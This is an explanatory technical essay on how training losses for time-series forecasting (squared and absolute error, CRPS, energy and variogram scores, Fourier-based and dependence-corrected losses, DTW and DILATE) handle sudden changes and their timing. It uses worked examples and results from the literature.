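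A lag on a chart therefore doesn't prove that the loss has harmed the model. Paletta and colleagues found that solar forecasting networks respond late to clouds, which could result from the training or from a lack of warning signs in the data. Comparing a model with persistence helps to distinguish these causes. Wang and You's model, which predicts video of the sky, needed much less reserve than persistence did, so images of approaching clouds contain information that recent output does not. A model that has access to such images but still lags by a full step is probably failing to use some of that information.

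### What squared error gets right

The MSE forecast in these examples correctly estimates average output. If there is a 30% chance of a drop to zero on each of a hundred separate afternoons, output after the possible drop will average about 0.7, which matches the MSE forecast, while the MAE forecast of 1 is too high by 43%. A company that buys fuel for the whole season needs the forecast of 0.7, even though output is never 0.7 on any single afternoon.

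Gneiting argues against asking for "a forecast" and then scoring it with whatever measure is available. In a simulation of 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset, a statistician who knows the true process always forecasts the true mean, and a pessimist forecasts 0.05 every day. The statistician has the lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, despite knowing nothing about the series. The asset usually has a low value and occasionally a very high one, so its median is less than half its mean. A forecaster who knows the process and reports the median has an absolute error of 0.86, lower than both. Gneiting concludes that whoever requests a forecast must either name the score in advance or name the statistic wanted and use a score for which that statistic is the best forecast.

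He also reviews Savage's (1971) theorem that, of the many scores whose best forecast is the mean, squared error is the only one, up to a constant factor, that depends on the forecast error alone. All of the scores with the mean as their best forecast give the same ramp in the seven-step example, so a developer who wants a different forecast has to target something other than the mean of each step.

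Another argument for MSE, given in AutoGluon's guide, is that it heavily penalises models that are slow to adapt to abrupt changes. This is true of changes that have already happened, but a grid operator needs a warning before output drops. Once output has fallen and new data show it, a model that keeps forecasting the old level incurs the full squared error at every step, and training will correct it.

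### Correct odds at each step

When there is a 30% chance of a drop, a useful forecast says that output will be 0 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. An operator given only the single value 0.7 or 1 would not learn this. Gneiting holds that forecasts should ideally be probability distributions like this one.

Many models approximate the distribution with quantiles. The outcome has a 10% chance of falling below the 10% quantile, and the median is the 50% quantile. A model learns the q-quantile by minimizing a weighted absolute error, which multiplies underestimates by q and overestimates by 1 − q. AutoGluon predicts nine quantiles by default, from 10% to 90%. In the example, the 10% and 20% quantiles are 0 and those from 40% upwards are 1, so the lower quantiles show the possible drop but the median does not.

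The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges a whole distribution against the value that occurred. If X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution and y is the outcome, then

$$\text{CRPS}=E|X-y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'|$$

The score is low if the draws lie close to the outcome, and subtracting half their average spread removes the penalty for spreading them to reflect real uncertainty. For a single-valued forecast, the spread is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error. The CRPS is a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true distribution. In the seven-step example, the forecast with the correct odds has a total expected CRPS of 8/7, compared with 12/7 for the sharp drop at step 4 and 16/7 for the ramp treated as a single-valued forecast.

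Developers of AI weather models also train ensembles, or sets of alternative forecasts, on the CRPS. In *PathFM*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Caltech and Amazon note that the usual estimate of the CRPS from a few samples can favour forecasts with too little spread. They use a corrected estimate that averages only over pairs of different samples.

CRPS applied step by step gives the same score to sets of paths with different shapes if they have the same probabilities at each step. In the example with a certain drop, every true path falls once and stays down. A forecaster who used the correct probabilities but drew each step independently would get the same CRPS at every step as one who drew from the true paths. The independent draws would produce an average of 0.71 false recoveries per path, and 65% of the paths would drop by step 3, compared with 43% of the true paths.

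Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove that any continuous distributions at two or more steps can be joined into paths in different ways, which give different probabilities to events such as crossing a threshold. Treating the steps as independent usually makes high or low spells too short. The opposite assumption is that each path stays at the same quantile of each step's forecast distribution. This happens to give the right paths for the certain drop. For the cloud that darkens exactly one of seven steps, it gives paths with either seven dark steps or none, while independent draws leave the cloud out of 34% of paths.

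This gap affects many current models. Perez-Diaz and colleagues surveyed time-series foundation models, which developers train on large collections of series and apply to new ones, and found that two thirds produce only a single value or a separate distribution for each step. *Deep Time Series Forecasting with Shape and Temporal Criteria* (Le Guen and Thome, 2021) reports that even probabilistic models that generate paths tend to blur them when they are trained on variants of MSE and the true futures are sharp steps.

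### Scores for whole paths

The energy score extends the CRPS from single values to paths. It replaces the absolute difference with the straight-line distance between two paths, which is the square root of their summed squared differences:

$$\text{ES}=E\lVert X-y\rVert-\tfrac12E\lVert X-X'\rVert$$

*Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023) describes it as strictly proper, meaning that only the true distribution of paths achieves the best expected score.

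The variogram score looks at how much a path changes between each pair of steps:

$$\text{VS}=\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\Big(|y_i-y_j|^p-E|X_i-X_j|^p\Big)^2$$

The weights w can make some pairs count more than others, and p is often 0.5. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) explains that Scheuerer and Hamill introduced this score because one-dimensional scores can already be used to evaluate each step, so a score for the whole path should focus on how the steps depend on each other.

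The seven-step drop gives a simple test of these scores. Both forecasts below have the correct odds at every step, but only one has realistic paths. Lower values are better, and the variogram weights are all 1.

| Expected score | True paths | Independent steps | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, summed over steps | 1.14 | 1.14 | 0% |
| Energy score | 0.67 | 0.71 | 6% |
| Variogram score | 4.00 | 4.68 | 17% |
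| CRPS for the time of the first drop | 1.14 | 1.36 | 19% |

The true paths get a better energy score, but only by 6%, a difference that chance could easily hide when the number of test windows is limited. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* traces this criticism to a 2013 study by Pinson and Tastu, who concluded that the energy score is poor at detecting wrong dependence. In one of that paper's own tests, the variogram score changed by about 25%. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) finds that computing the energy score on small patches and combining the results detects wrong dependence better than the plain energy score does, but less well than the variogram score.

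Like squared error, the energy score does not depend on the order of the time steps. The true distribution still has the best expected score, but imperfect forecasts get no credit for predicting a change at nearly the right time.

The variogram score misses other errors because it depends only on the absolute size of the differences between steps. Adding the same amount to every value of a forecast leaves the score unchanged, and so does turning the path upside down. For example, a forecast that output will rise from 0 to 1 at step 4 scores the same as a forecast that it will fall from 1 to 0 at that step. The score is therefore proper but not strictly proper, as *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) notes, which means that some wrong forecasts can tie with the right one. That paper recommends using several proper scores together. *Generation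 and Evaluation of Space-Time Trajectories of Photovoltaic Power* (2016) applies the variogram score to solar power because the energy score handles dependence poorly.

Applying the CRPS to the time of the first drop comes closest to measuring what an operator wants to know. Of the scores in the table, it separates the two forecasts best, but it depends on the threshold that defines a drop and ignores everything after that drop, including whether output recovers.

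Yao and colleagues designed a benchmark of 94 forecasting tasks that combines six path scores, including these three. They also designed PathFM, a model that generates complete paths, and its larger version won on this benchmark with a score of 0.546 (higher is better). TimesFM-3, a Google model that outputs quantiles for each step, scored 0.487, though it had the best scores on both of their step-by-step benchmarks. To turn TimesFM-3's quantiles into paths, they had to assume either that the steps were independent or that each path stayed at the same relative level throughout. Both assumptions are crude, and the gap partly reflects them. PathFM's clearest gains over TimesFM-3 were in changes between steps, totals and maxima, not in event timing.

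A model that generates good paths can still supply the average. Perez-Diaz and colleagues show that paths convert to quantiles, medians or means without further assumptions. Averaging many true paths of the seven-step drop, for example, reproduces the ramp. The main drawback of generating paths is the computing time, which helps explain why the developers of Chronos, a model that samples paths, moved to quantiles in later versions. Yao and colleagues compared fine-tuned versions of the original Chronos and its successor Chronos-2 on 135 simulated chaotic systems. At 512 steps, the original had the larger pointwise error, 47% against 40%. But over longer runs, the range of values in its forecasts was far closer to that of the real systems, with a distance of 0.41 against 9.69. PathFM beat both models on both measures, at 35% and 0.25.

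## What training on many series adds

A training loss averages over thousands of forecast windows, often from many different series, and most of those windows contain no sudden change. A model may therefore learn little about sudden changes, even when its input contains some warning signs of them.

### How an average hides rare changes

Suppose 2% of windows contain a sudden change. A model has an MSE of 0.05 on ordinary windows and 0.50 on the windows where it misses a change, so its average is

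$$0.98\times0.05+0.02\times0.50=0.049+0.010=0.059$$

Halving the error on the changes lowers this average by 0.0050, and reducing the error on ordinary windows by 10% lowers it by 0.0049. The two improvements look almost the same in the average, although the first might give a grid operator a warning and the second only reduces small errors in steady output.

Training follows the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. Under squared error, each forecast value contributes to the gradient in proportion to its error. The typical error is about 0.71 in a window with a missed change and 0.22 in an ordinary one, so a window with a missed change contributes roughly three times as much. But there are 49 times as many ordinary windows, and they supply about 94% of the total if directions are ignored. Under MAE, errors of all sizes contribute equally, and the share from windows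 with changes drops from 6% to 2%. *The Procrustean Bed of Time Series* calls this uniform contribution "gradient fatigue" because it is weak where a large correction is needed.

Much of what ordinary windows contribute to the gradient is noise that cancels out. The imbalance is harmful when an adjustment improves forecasts of changes but worsens forecasts elsewhere. In this example, training will halve the error on changes only if the MSE on ordinary windows stays below about 0.055. A large network may be able to improve both, but progress can still be slow because training programs usually estimate the gradient from small random batches, and a batch of 32 windows has a 52% chance of containing no change.

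Developers usually use the same average to choose between models, keeping the version with the lowest error on a validation set of windows held back from training. Suppose model A has an MSE of 0.045 on ordinary windows and 0.50 on changes, while model B has 0.050 and 0.25. If 2% of windows contain changes, their averages are 0.0541 and 0.0540. A validation set of 1,000 windows should then contain about 20 changes, but 16 or 24 would be unremarkable. Model A has the lower error with 16 changes (0.0523 versus 0.0532), and model B has the lower error with 24 (0.0548 versus 0.0559).

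A second criterion can help decide near-ties like this. In *Expectations vs. Realities*, Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026) recommend keeping MSE as the main requirement, then choosing among the near-best models by how realistically their forecasts vary. For each horizon, they compare the distribution of forecast values across all windows with the distribution of outcomes. On nine real datasets, accepting an MSE up to 5% higher improved this match by a median of 17.3%, and by more than 30% on some datasets. The measure doesn't account for timing, so a model that predicted drops in the wrong windows could still score well. Green and colleagues treat it as a minimum requirement for a realistic forecast.

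### Giving changes more weight

The obvious remedy is to multiply the loss on windows with changes (reweighting) or to show the model those windows more often (oversampling). Both have the same effect on the average gradient. To give windows with changes and ordinary windows equal total weight, the developer would have to count each window with a change 49 times.

As Gneiting's formula for weighted errors implies, the model then overstates the risk. With a weight of 49, it assigns a 50% chance to a change whose true chance is 2%, and 95% to one whose true chance is 30%. If the change is a drop from 1 to 0 at a known time, the best forecast under MSE on a quiet afternoon falls from 0.98 to 0.5. A developer whose model outputs probabilities can correct this afterwards by dividing the odds by 49, but few users of a single-valued forecast would know to do so.

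Weights that depend only on the input don't have this problem. Suppose the developer gives more weight to every window in which clouds are approaching, whether or not output then fell. For any given sky, all outcomes get the same extra weight, so the best forecast stays the same and the model fits those skies more closely. This requires an input that shows when a change is likely. Neither method creates new examples. A set of 10,000 windows with 200 changes still has 200 changes however often the model sees them, and since windows usually overlap, those changes may come from far fewer separate events.

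Pooling different kinds of series adds another kind of averaging. Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue against universal forecasting models on these grounds. In their example, a reading that falls to zero and stays there may come from a disconnected battery sensor or from a shop that has closed for the night. Only the shop's sales will recover in the morning. If the input doesn't identify the source, the forecast with the lowest MSE for the next morning is an average of the two outcomes, weighted by how common each is in the training data. A label or a few more days of history would identify the source, so this objection to universal models is weaker than Dai and colleagues suggest. Their main illustration, the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, is also flawed. They say it could come from a steady trend or from a system settling towards a target of 10, but under their equation for the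 second case, the steps would already be shrinking.

### The claim that pointwise losses are biased

Several recent papers instead argue that MSE is biased because it ignores the dependence between future steps. If output is higher than expected at 2:00 pm, it will probably be higher than expected at 2:01 pm too, but MSE doesn't take this into account.

*FreDF* (2024) introduced the argument, and Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DistDF*, give it in a simpler form. Let e be the list of errors in a window and Σ the covariance matrix of the future steps given the history, which records how much each step varies and how the steps vary together. Leaving out constants, the weighted loss that suits Gaussian errors, called the negative log-likelihood, differs from the squared error by

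$$\text{Bias}=e^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}e-e^{\top}e$$

This difference does not vanish when future steps are correlated, and the electricity data described earlier are not unusual in having such correlations. On a weather dataset, *FreDF* found that about 37.5% of the partial correlations between future steps exceeded 0.3. On a traffic dataset, Wang and colleagues found that just over half of the correlations exceeded 0.1.

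The proposed losses are designed to remove the correlations or account for them. FreDF applies a Fourier transform, which rewrites a window as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and compares the forecast with the outcome wave by wave. After the transform, only about 3.6% of the partial correlations on the weather data exceeded 0.1. FreDF's full loss combines the absolute errors of the waves with ordinary MSE. *Time-o1* (2025) applies the same idea to principal components, which are weighted sums of the steps, ordered by how much of the variation they capture.

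*Quadratic Direct Forecast for Training Multi-Step Time-Series Forecast Models* keeps the squared errors and learns the weights that combine them. Its method, QDF, starts from plain MSE and splits the training data in two. It trains the model on one part with the current weights, then adjusts them so that the trained model does better on the other part. DistDF instead adds a term to MSE that compares the means and covariances of histories joined to forecasts with those of histories joined to outcomes.

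The most specific criticism of these losses comes from later papers by an overlapping group of researchers, with Licheng Pan a co-author throughout. *Quadratic Direct Forecast* objects that FreDF and Time-o1 remove correlations across the whole dataset, whereas the argument about bias concerns the correlations that remain once the history is known. Wang and colleagues agree, and add that an earlier derivation of the bias started from the wrong distribution. *Deep Time-Series Forecasting Needs Kernelized Moment Balancing* (2026) criticises all four losses, including DistDF, for matching forecasts and outcomes on only one or two predefined statistics. Its own method searches a very large family of functions for those whose averages currently differ most between forecasts and outcomes, and penalises the differences alongside MSE. It allows some mismatch without penalty, partly because "outliers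 or abrupt shocks" can produce large differences that it regards as spurious, although a grid operator needs forecasts to predict some of those shocks.

These papers dispute how completely each loss removes the bias. Whether removing it would make a model forecast sudden changes is a separate matter.

### Measuring the neglected dependence

*The Procrustean Bed of Time Series* makes a broader claim. It regards the correlations in the FreDF line of work as a symptom and locates the fault in scoring each step separately at all. It measures the neglected dependence with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log ratio between the true probability of a sequence and its probability under a simpler description. Here the simpler description treats every step as independent:

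$$E\left[\log\frac{f(y_1,\dots,y_H)}{f(y_1)\cdots f(y_H)}\right]=\frac{H-p}{2}\log\frac{\sigma_y^2}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}+C_p$$

The right-hand side holds for a stable Gaussian AR(p) process, in which each value is a weighted sum of the previous p values plus noise. Here σ_y² is the variance of the series, σ_ε² is the variance of the noise, and C_p doesn't depend on the horizon. The divergence therefore grows as the window gets longer and as each step becomes more predictable from the ones before.

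In an AR(1) process, each value is a fraction φ of the previous one plus noise. The variance ratio is 1/(1 − φ²), and C₁ is zero. With φ = 0.9, the ratio is 5.26, so each step after the first adds 0.83 to the divergence, which reaches 78.9 for a 96-step window and 597 for a 720-step window. With φ = 0.5, the divergence for a 96-step window is 13.7.

The preprint concludes from this that the bias is greater for more predictable series. That doesn't follow for forecasting, because the formula leaves out the history that the model receives. In a noiseless sine wave, the steps depend on one another completely, so the divergence is infinite. But given a few past values, every future value is certain, and no dependence remains for the loss to leave out. MSE is zero for the correct curve and positive for any other.

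The preprint's simulations have a similar difficulty, because any model with a small fitting error would produce the result they report, whatever loss its developers used. The simulations add an increasingly strong regular signal to a fixed amount of noise, and compare each model's error with the lowest error a linear forecast could achieve. The ratio rises with the signal, which the preprint presents as confirmation. A model that always fails to capture 1% of the signal's variance would show the same rise. If the noise has a variance of 1, that model's error is 1.1 times the minimum when the signal variance is 10, and 11 times the minimum when it is 1,000.

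A test on sine waves is better evidence. A network trained with MSE captured the wave's rough course but distorted its shape. When the loss instead compared the amplitude and phase of each frequency, the network recovered the wave cleanly. The correct curve minimizes both losses, so the difference must lie in how easily training reaches it.

In the preprint's tests on real data, replacing MSE with a weighted absolute error on Fourier components improved results in 55 of 60 comparisons and tied in 2, across six datasets and five model designs. For one design, iTransformer, average MSE fell by 5.2% and average MAE by 5.0% on 11 datasets. These gains are broad enough to justify a developer trying such a loss.

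### What the corrections do to the best forecast

Suppose there is unlimited data and a model that can produce any forecast. Let W be a weighting matrix that is positive definite, meaning that every non-zero set of errors has a positive loss, and let μ be the conditional mean of the window. The expected loss of a forecast x splits in the same way as the squared error of a single step:

$$E\big[(Y-x)^{\top}W(Y-x)\big]=E\big[(Y-\mu)^{\top}W(Y-\mu)\big]+(\mu-x)^{\top}W(\mu-x)$$

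Again, only the second term depends on the forecast, and it is zero only when x = μ. MSE, the Gaussian log-likelihood and QDF with any fixed set of weights therefore have the same best forecast. The "bias" in these papers is a difference between two losses, and doesn't shift the forecast that minimises them. If a drop is certain but its timing is not, the best forecast is still a ramp even with the bias corrected.

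The weights can matter when data is limited. Suppose two future steps have the same mean, the second has nine times the variance of the first, and their errors are uncorrelated. Estimating the mean with equal weights takes about 2.8 times as many windows to reach the same accuracy as weighting each step by the inverse of its variance. QDF can plausibly help neural networks in this way because they share parameters across steps. A linear model with separate coefficients for each step doesn't benefit, because the weighted loss and MSE lead to the same coefficients. If X holds the inputs, E the errors and W the weights, minimizing the weighted loss requires XᵀEW = 0. Multiplying by W⁻¹ gives XᵀE = 0, which is the condition for minimizing MSE.

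The weights also change how imperfect forecasts rank, and for sudden changes the new ranking can be worse. For an AR(1) process with φ = 0.9, the log-likelihood comes down to the sum of (e_h − 0.9e_{h−1})², with e₀ = 0. This is how it scores the earlier 20-step window, where the series drops from 1 to 0 halfway through:

| Forecast | Squared error, summed | Weighted for dependence |
|---|---|---|
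| No change | 10 | 1.09 |
| Flat line at 0.5 | 5 | 1.20 |
| Full drop, five steps late | 5 | 1.85 |
| Half the drop, on time | 2.5 | 0.27 |
| Full drop, two steps late | 2 | 1.82 |
| Straight slope | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| Full drop, one step late | 1 | 1.81 |

Under the weighted loss, forecasting the full drop one step late scores worse than forecasting no drop. The loss is large wherever the error jumps. The late forecast's error jumps at the real drop and again at the forecast drop, while the no-change forecast's error jumps only at the real drop. The double penalty that plain squared error applies to displaced spikes therefore applies to lasting changes as well. QDF learns its weights from data, so its rankings may differ, but the theory gives no reason to expect it to penalize small delays less.

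Replacing squared error with absolute error changes the best forecast for each frequency component from its mean to its median. The Fourier transform alone does not change the best forecast because, as *The Procrustean Bed of Time Series* notes, the total squared error is the same over the frequency components as over the time steps.

Absolute error on the Fourier transform can favour a sharper or a flatter forecast than MSE, depending on the odds. In a two-step example, output is now 1 and may stay at 1 (40% likely), fall to 0 at the second step (30%) or fall to 0 at the first (30%). The forecast with the lowest MSE is 0.7 followed by 0.4, while the one with the lowest MAE is 1 followed by 0, a sharp drop. For two steps, the Fourier transform is their sum and their difference, apart from scaling. The median sum is 1 and the median difference is 0, so absolute error on the transform is lowest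 for 0.5 followed by 0.5, a flat line that matches none of the three possible futures. If the drop at the second step were 60% likely and the other two futures 20% each, the same loss would favour the sharp drop.

DistDF changes the target too, because its extra term rewards forecasts that vary as much as the outcomes do. In a simplified version with one future step and no history in the comparison, let γ be the weight on that term and r the correlation between forecast and outcome. With r held fixed, the best forecast varies r + γ(1 − r) times as much as the outcome, compared with r times under MSE. At r = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, the forecast has 75% of the true variation instead of 50%, but its changes are not necessarily better timed.

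Such matching also has limits. Green and colleagues prove that, whenever the outcome is uncertain given the history, no single-valued forecast can both minimise MSE and have the same distribution as the outcomes. Kernelized moment balancing has a related limit, because a single-valued forecast has only one value for a given history while the outcome has several possible ones, so the two can never match on every function.

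The reported gains are in MSE and MAE. A lower expected MSE on new data means a forecast closer to the conditional mean, so these results support the view that the new losses make training more effective, but they can't show that the models have started to predict sharp changes. In the example with 2% of changes, a model could cut its average MSE by 5.2% just by lowering its MSE on ordinary windows from 0.050 to 0.047. Over 44 dataset and horizon combinations, the preprint's loss ranked first 31 times on MAE and 17 times on MSE, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from training on absolute error. Comparing it with a model trained on plain MAE would show how much the Fourier transform adds.

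### Changes that nothing in the input announces

If a change is equally likely whatever the input, a model can't learn to predict when it will happen, whichever loss is used in training. The loss only determines how the forecast represents that uncertainty.

Green and colleagues measure this limit as the share of the outcome's variance that remains once the history is known. They ran the Mackey–Glass system, a standard source of irregular oscillations, with added noise 1,000 times from each starting history. In one setting, the share was 0.05 at 20 steps ahead, 0.57 at 100 and 0.87 at 200. A perfect forecast of the mean would have about 97%, 66% and 36% of the outcome's standard deviation at those horizons. The models with the lowest MSE had realistic variation at 20 steps but not at 200, where neither a larger model nor better training could have combined the lowest MSE with realistic variation.

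Dai and colleagues apply the same reasoning to outside events such as a market crash or a policy change. A model that receives only past values has an error floor, which they say grows with the size and variance of the unseen event. Strictly, only the unpredictable part of the event raises the floor, because a model can learn even a large effect if it always has the same size and comes at the same time each week.

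Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, tested how much models benefit from information about when a change happens. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on sequences of 30 examples in which the rule linking input to output changed once. The change came between the 10th and 20th examples in training and at the 12th in the tests. Some models received no information about the change's position, some the range of possible positions, some the exact position in advance, and some the exact position only after the change.

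Every model's average error over 5,000 test sequences jumped at the change. With advance notice, the error rose only to about that of a forecaster with no data on the new rule, because the model stopped relying on the old one. Without notice, it was almost ten times as high. Models that learned the position of the change afterwards caught up after one step, while the others needed several more examples. The models without advance notice also did worse before the change, because they had to allow for a switch at any moment.

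Dudley and colleagues also compared these models with the best possible strategies. A model given only the range of possible positions for the change closely matched Bayesian model averaging, which weighs every possible change point by its probability and is optimal under squared error. The model's large error at the change therefore came from missing information, and better training could have removed very little of that error. The results were similar when the sequences were 40-step paths of a changing physical system.

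They then tested an existing forecasting model on records of infectious diseases in Thailand from 1980 to 2021. Without retraining the model, they gave it the distance to known policy changes. This lowered the MAE by about 25% for three-step forecasts made shortly before a change. Every version also received the expected direction of the shift, so the comparison isolates the value of timing. In practice, a health agency would have to predict that direction itself.

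The same kind of information, given as the distance to the nearest Federal Reserve policy statement, also lowered the MAE of next-day forecasts of the US federal funds rate and the S&P 500 share index. This result is harder to interpret because the Federal Reserve schedules only eight policy meetings a year and the reported error is an average over all business days. The average doesn't show whether the forecasts improved around the announcements or on the quiet days between them.

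## Losses that score shape and timing

A forecast that shows a drop two minutes late is wrong at two steps, and a pointwise loss counts both errors in full. Dynamic time warping (DTW) stretches the time axes of the two series so that similar parts line up, then adds up the errors that remain. DILATE, which Le Guen and Thome proposed in 2019, combines DTW with a separate penalty for the stretching. Later losses describe shape in other ways, and some make no allowance for delay.

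### Dynamic time warping

Suppose a solar farm's output over eight steps is 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. One forecast predicts the full drop two steps late: 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. Another predicts 0.5 at every step. Both have an MSE of 0.25.

DTW starts from a grid with one row for each forecast step and one column for each outcome step. The cell in row h and column j holds the squared difference between forecast value h and outcome value j. A path then runs from the top left cell to the bottom right one, and each move goes one cell down, one cell right or one cell diagonally. Every cell on the path pairs a forecast step with an outcome step. These rules keep both series in order and give every step at least one partner, but one step may have several. DTW is the total cost of the cheapest path:

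$$\text{DTW}(\hat y,y)=\min_{\text{paths}}\sum_{(h,j)\,\in\,\text{path}}(\hat y_h-y_j)^2$$

There are 48,639 possible paths for eight steps and about 46 trillion for 20. A program doesn't have to try them all, because the cheapest route to any cell must come through one of three neighbours. If D(h, j) is the cost of the cheapest route to a cell, then

$$D(h,j)=(\hat y_h-y_j)^2+\min\{D(h-1,j),\;D(h,j-1),\;D(h-1,j-1)\}$$

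The program fills in the grid from the top left, and the last cell gives the answer.

For the late drop, the path pairs the forecast's six ones with the outcome's four ones, and the forecast's two zeros with the outcome's four zeros. Every pair matches, so the DTW is 0. For the flat line, every cell is 0.25, so the path with the smallest sum is the shortest one, which runs through the eight cells on the diagonal, and the DTW is 2.0.

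DTW alone doesn't measure when a change happens or how long it lasts. A forecast that drops after the first step or after the seventh also scores 0. A forecast dip of one minute matches a real dip of ten minutes perfectly, although a battery would need to supply ten times as much energy to cover the longer one.

### A smooth version for training

Exact DTW is awkward to train on. As a forecast changes, the cheapest path can switch suddenly to a different alignment, and the slope of the loss then jumps. Soft-DTW, which Cuturi and Blondel introduced in 2017, replaces the minimum with a smooth function of the costs of all paths:

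$$\text{DTW}_\gamma=-\gamma\log\sum_{\text{paths}}e^{-\text{cost}/\gamma}$$

Alignment paths with a small total mismatch dominate the sum, and the result approaches exact DTW as γ approaches zero. Le Guen and Thome found in 2021 that a very small γ made training harder and its results more variable, while a large γ blurred the alignment. They set γ to 0.01.

Because of the smoothing, the score also falls as more paths tie for the lowest total error. In the eight-step example with γ = 0.01, the forecast with the late drop has 1,617 paths with zero total error and a soft-DTW of −0.074. A perfect forecast has 3,969 such paths and scores −0.083. The perfect forecast scores better here, but Le Guen and Thome note that soft-DTW is not always lowest when the two series are identical. Mensch and Blondel published a normalised version that corrects this. Le Guen and Thome tried it, but it took more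 computing time and did not improve their results.

### DILATE's two terms

DILATE uses soft-DTW as its shape term. Its timing term is a form of the temporal distortion index (TDI), which measures how far the alignment path strays from the diagonal. On the diagonal, each forecast step has the outcome at the same step as its partner. A cell that pairs step h with step j adds (h − j)²/H² to the penalty, so

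$$L_{\text{time}}=\sum_{(h,j)\,\in\,\text{path}}\frac{(h-j)^2}{H^2},\qquad L_{\text{DILATE}}=\alpha\,L_{\text{shape}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{time}}$$

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. In training, the timing term is a weighted average over all alignment paths, with more weight on paths with lower total alignment error.

For the late drop, the path nearest the diagonal strays by 1, 2, 2 and 1 steps, for a penalty of (1 + 4 + 4 + 1)/64 = 10/64, or 0.156. The average over all the tied paths is higher, at 0.42, and even a perfect forecast gets 0.14, because its level stretches can align in many ways. With exact DTW and the path nearest the diagonal, forecasts of the eight-step drop score as follows:

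| Forecast | MSE | DTW | Timing term | DILATE, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full drop, two steps late | 0.250 | 0 | 0.156 | 0.078 |
| Flat line at 0.5 | 0.250 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 29% of the drop, on time | 0.250 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Straight slope | 0.082 | 0.656 | 0 | 0.328 |
| No change | 0.500 | 4.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The late drop now has the best score, and the slope has lost the advantage it had under MSE. The timing term is meaningless without the shape term, because the flat line gets a timing penalty of zero simply by containing no change that could come at the wrong time. Le Guen and Thome found the same problem in training, where the MSE and shape error of their forecasts rose sharply as α approached zero.

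DILATE helps less when a forecast gets the size of a change wrong. A forecast that puts the drop at the right time but at only 29% of its actual size scores no better than the flat line, because stretching the time axis can't make a small drop larger. If a forecast gets only the size of a lasting change wrong, DTW equals the sum of squared errors.

The penalty for delay also grows in a different way. When a lasting drop comes d steps late, the timing term is

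$$\frac{d(d+1)(2d+1)}{3H^2}$$

DILATE's timing penalty rises roughly with the cube of the delay, whereas squared error rises in proportion to it. In an hour-long forecast with a drop halfway through, MSE ranks a straight slope above any sharp drop that is more than five minutes late. DILATE with α = 0.5 ranks a sharp drop above the slope even when the drop is 29 minutes late. That ranking is of little use to a grid operator who can accept an error of three minutes.

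Forecasts with misplaced spikes benefit most from losses that score shape and timing. Suppose a one-step spike of height 1 occurs at step 2 and the forecast puts it at step 4. The total squared error is 2, compared with 1 for a forecast that omits the spike. DILATE with α = 0.5 removes this double penalty, scoring the misplaced spike at 0.11 and the omission at 0.5.

These rankings depend on the units of the data. The shape term grows with the square of the size of the change, but the timing term doesn't depend on size. In the eight-step example with α = 0.5, a late drop scores better than a flat line halfway between the two levels only if the drop is larger than about 0.28. Under MSE, the size of the drop didn't affect the ranking. Rescaling the data can therefore change which forecasts score best under DILATE, unless the developer also adjusts α.

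### When the timing is uncertain

When a drop is sure to happen but its timing is uncertain, the best forecast under MSE is a ramp. If the drop is equally likely at each of seven steps, the ramp has an expected DILATE loss of 0.52 with α = 0.5, while a forecast of a full drop at step 4 has an expected loss of 0.29. Training on DILATE therefore pushes a model towards a sharp drop near the middle of the possible times.

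MAE also favours a sharp drop in that case, but when the timing of a brief dip is uncertain, it favours a forecast that leaves the dip out. DILATE favours one that includes it. If a cloud will darken exactly one of the seven steps, a forecast with a dip at step 4 has an expected DILATE loss of 0.34. The expected loss is 0.43 for the mean forecast, which is a flat line at 6/7, and 0.50 for the forecast MAE favours, which has no dip.

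These forecasts, like the sharp drop that MAE rewards, make the timing of the change look more certain than it is. But unlike the flat line and the ramp, they show the operator that a change is coming.

### The 2019 experiments

Le Guen and Thome tested DILATE on three datasets. In the artificial one, the input has two peaks of random height and position, and the outcome is a single step. The difference between the peaks' heights sets the size of the step, and the distance between them sets its position, plus a random shift of up to three time steps. No model can predict that shift, and this kind of uncertainty makes MSE favour a ramp. The other datasets were 5,000 electrocardiograms, with 56 time steps to predict, and hourly road traffic in California, with 24.

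They used two small networks, a fully connected one with a single layer of 128 units and a recurrent one, which processes the input step by step. They trained each network ten times with each of three losses, MSE, soft-DTW and DILATE. The table gives the average results for networks trained on MSE, then for those trained on DILATE. Lower values are better throughout.

| Dataset and network | MSE (×100) | DTW (×100) | TDI (×10) |
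|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, fully connected | 1.65 → 1.67 | 38.6 → 32.1 | 15.3 → 13.8 |
| Artificial, recurrent | 1.10 → 1.21 | 24.6 → 23.1 | 17.2 → 14.8 |
| Heartbeats, fully connected | 31.5 → 37.2 | 19.5 → 17.7 | 7.58 → 7.21 |
| Heartbeats, recurrent | 21.2 → 30.3 | 17.8 → 16.1 | 8.27 → 6.59 |
| Traffic, fully connected | 0.62 → 1.93 | 24.6 → 23.1 | 16.8 → 16.7 |
| Traffic, recurrent | 0.89 → 1.00 | 24.6 → 23.0 | 15.4 → 14.4 |

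DILATE improved DTW and TDI in all six rows. The DTW improvement was statistically significant in five rows and the TDI improvement in three. Training on soft-DTW alone gave similar shape scores, but its timing and MSE were significantly worse than DILATE's in every case.

The increase in MSE from training with DILATE varied widely between datasets. On the artificial data, the fully connected network's DTW improved by 17% with almost no increase in MSE. On traffic, the same network's MSE tripled, while DTW improved by 6% and timing did not meaningfully improve. DILATE may have added so little there because traffic follows a strong daily pattern that pointwise training can already learn.

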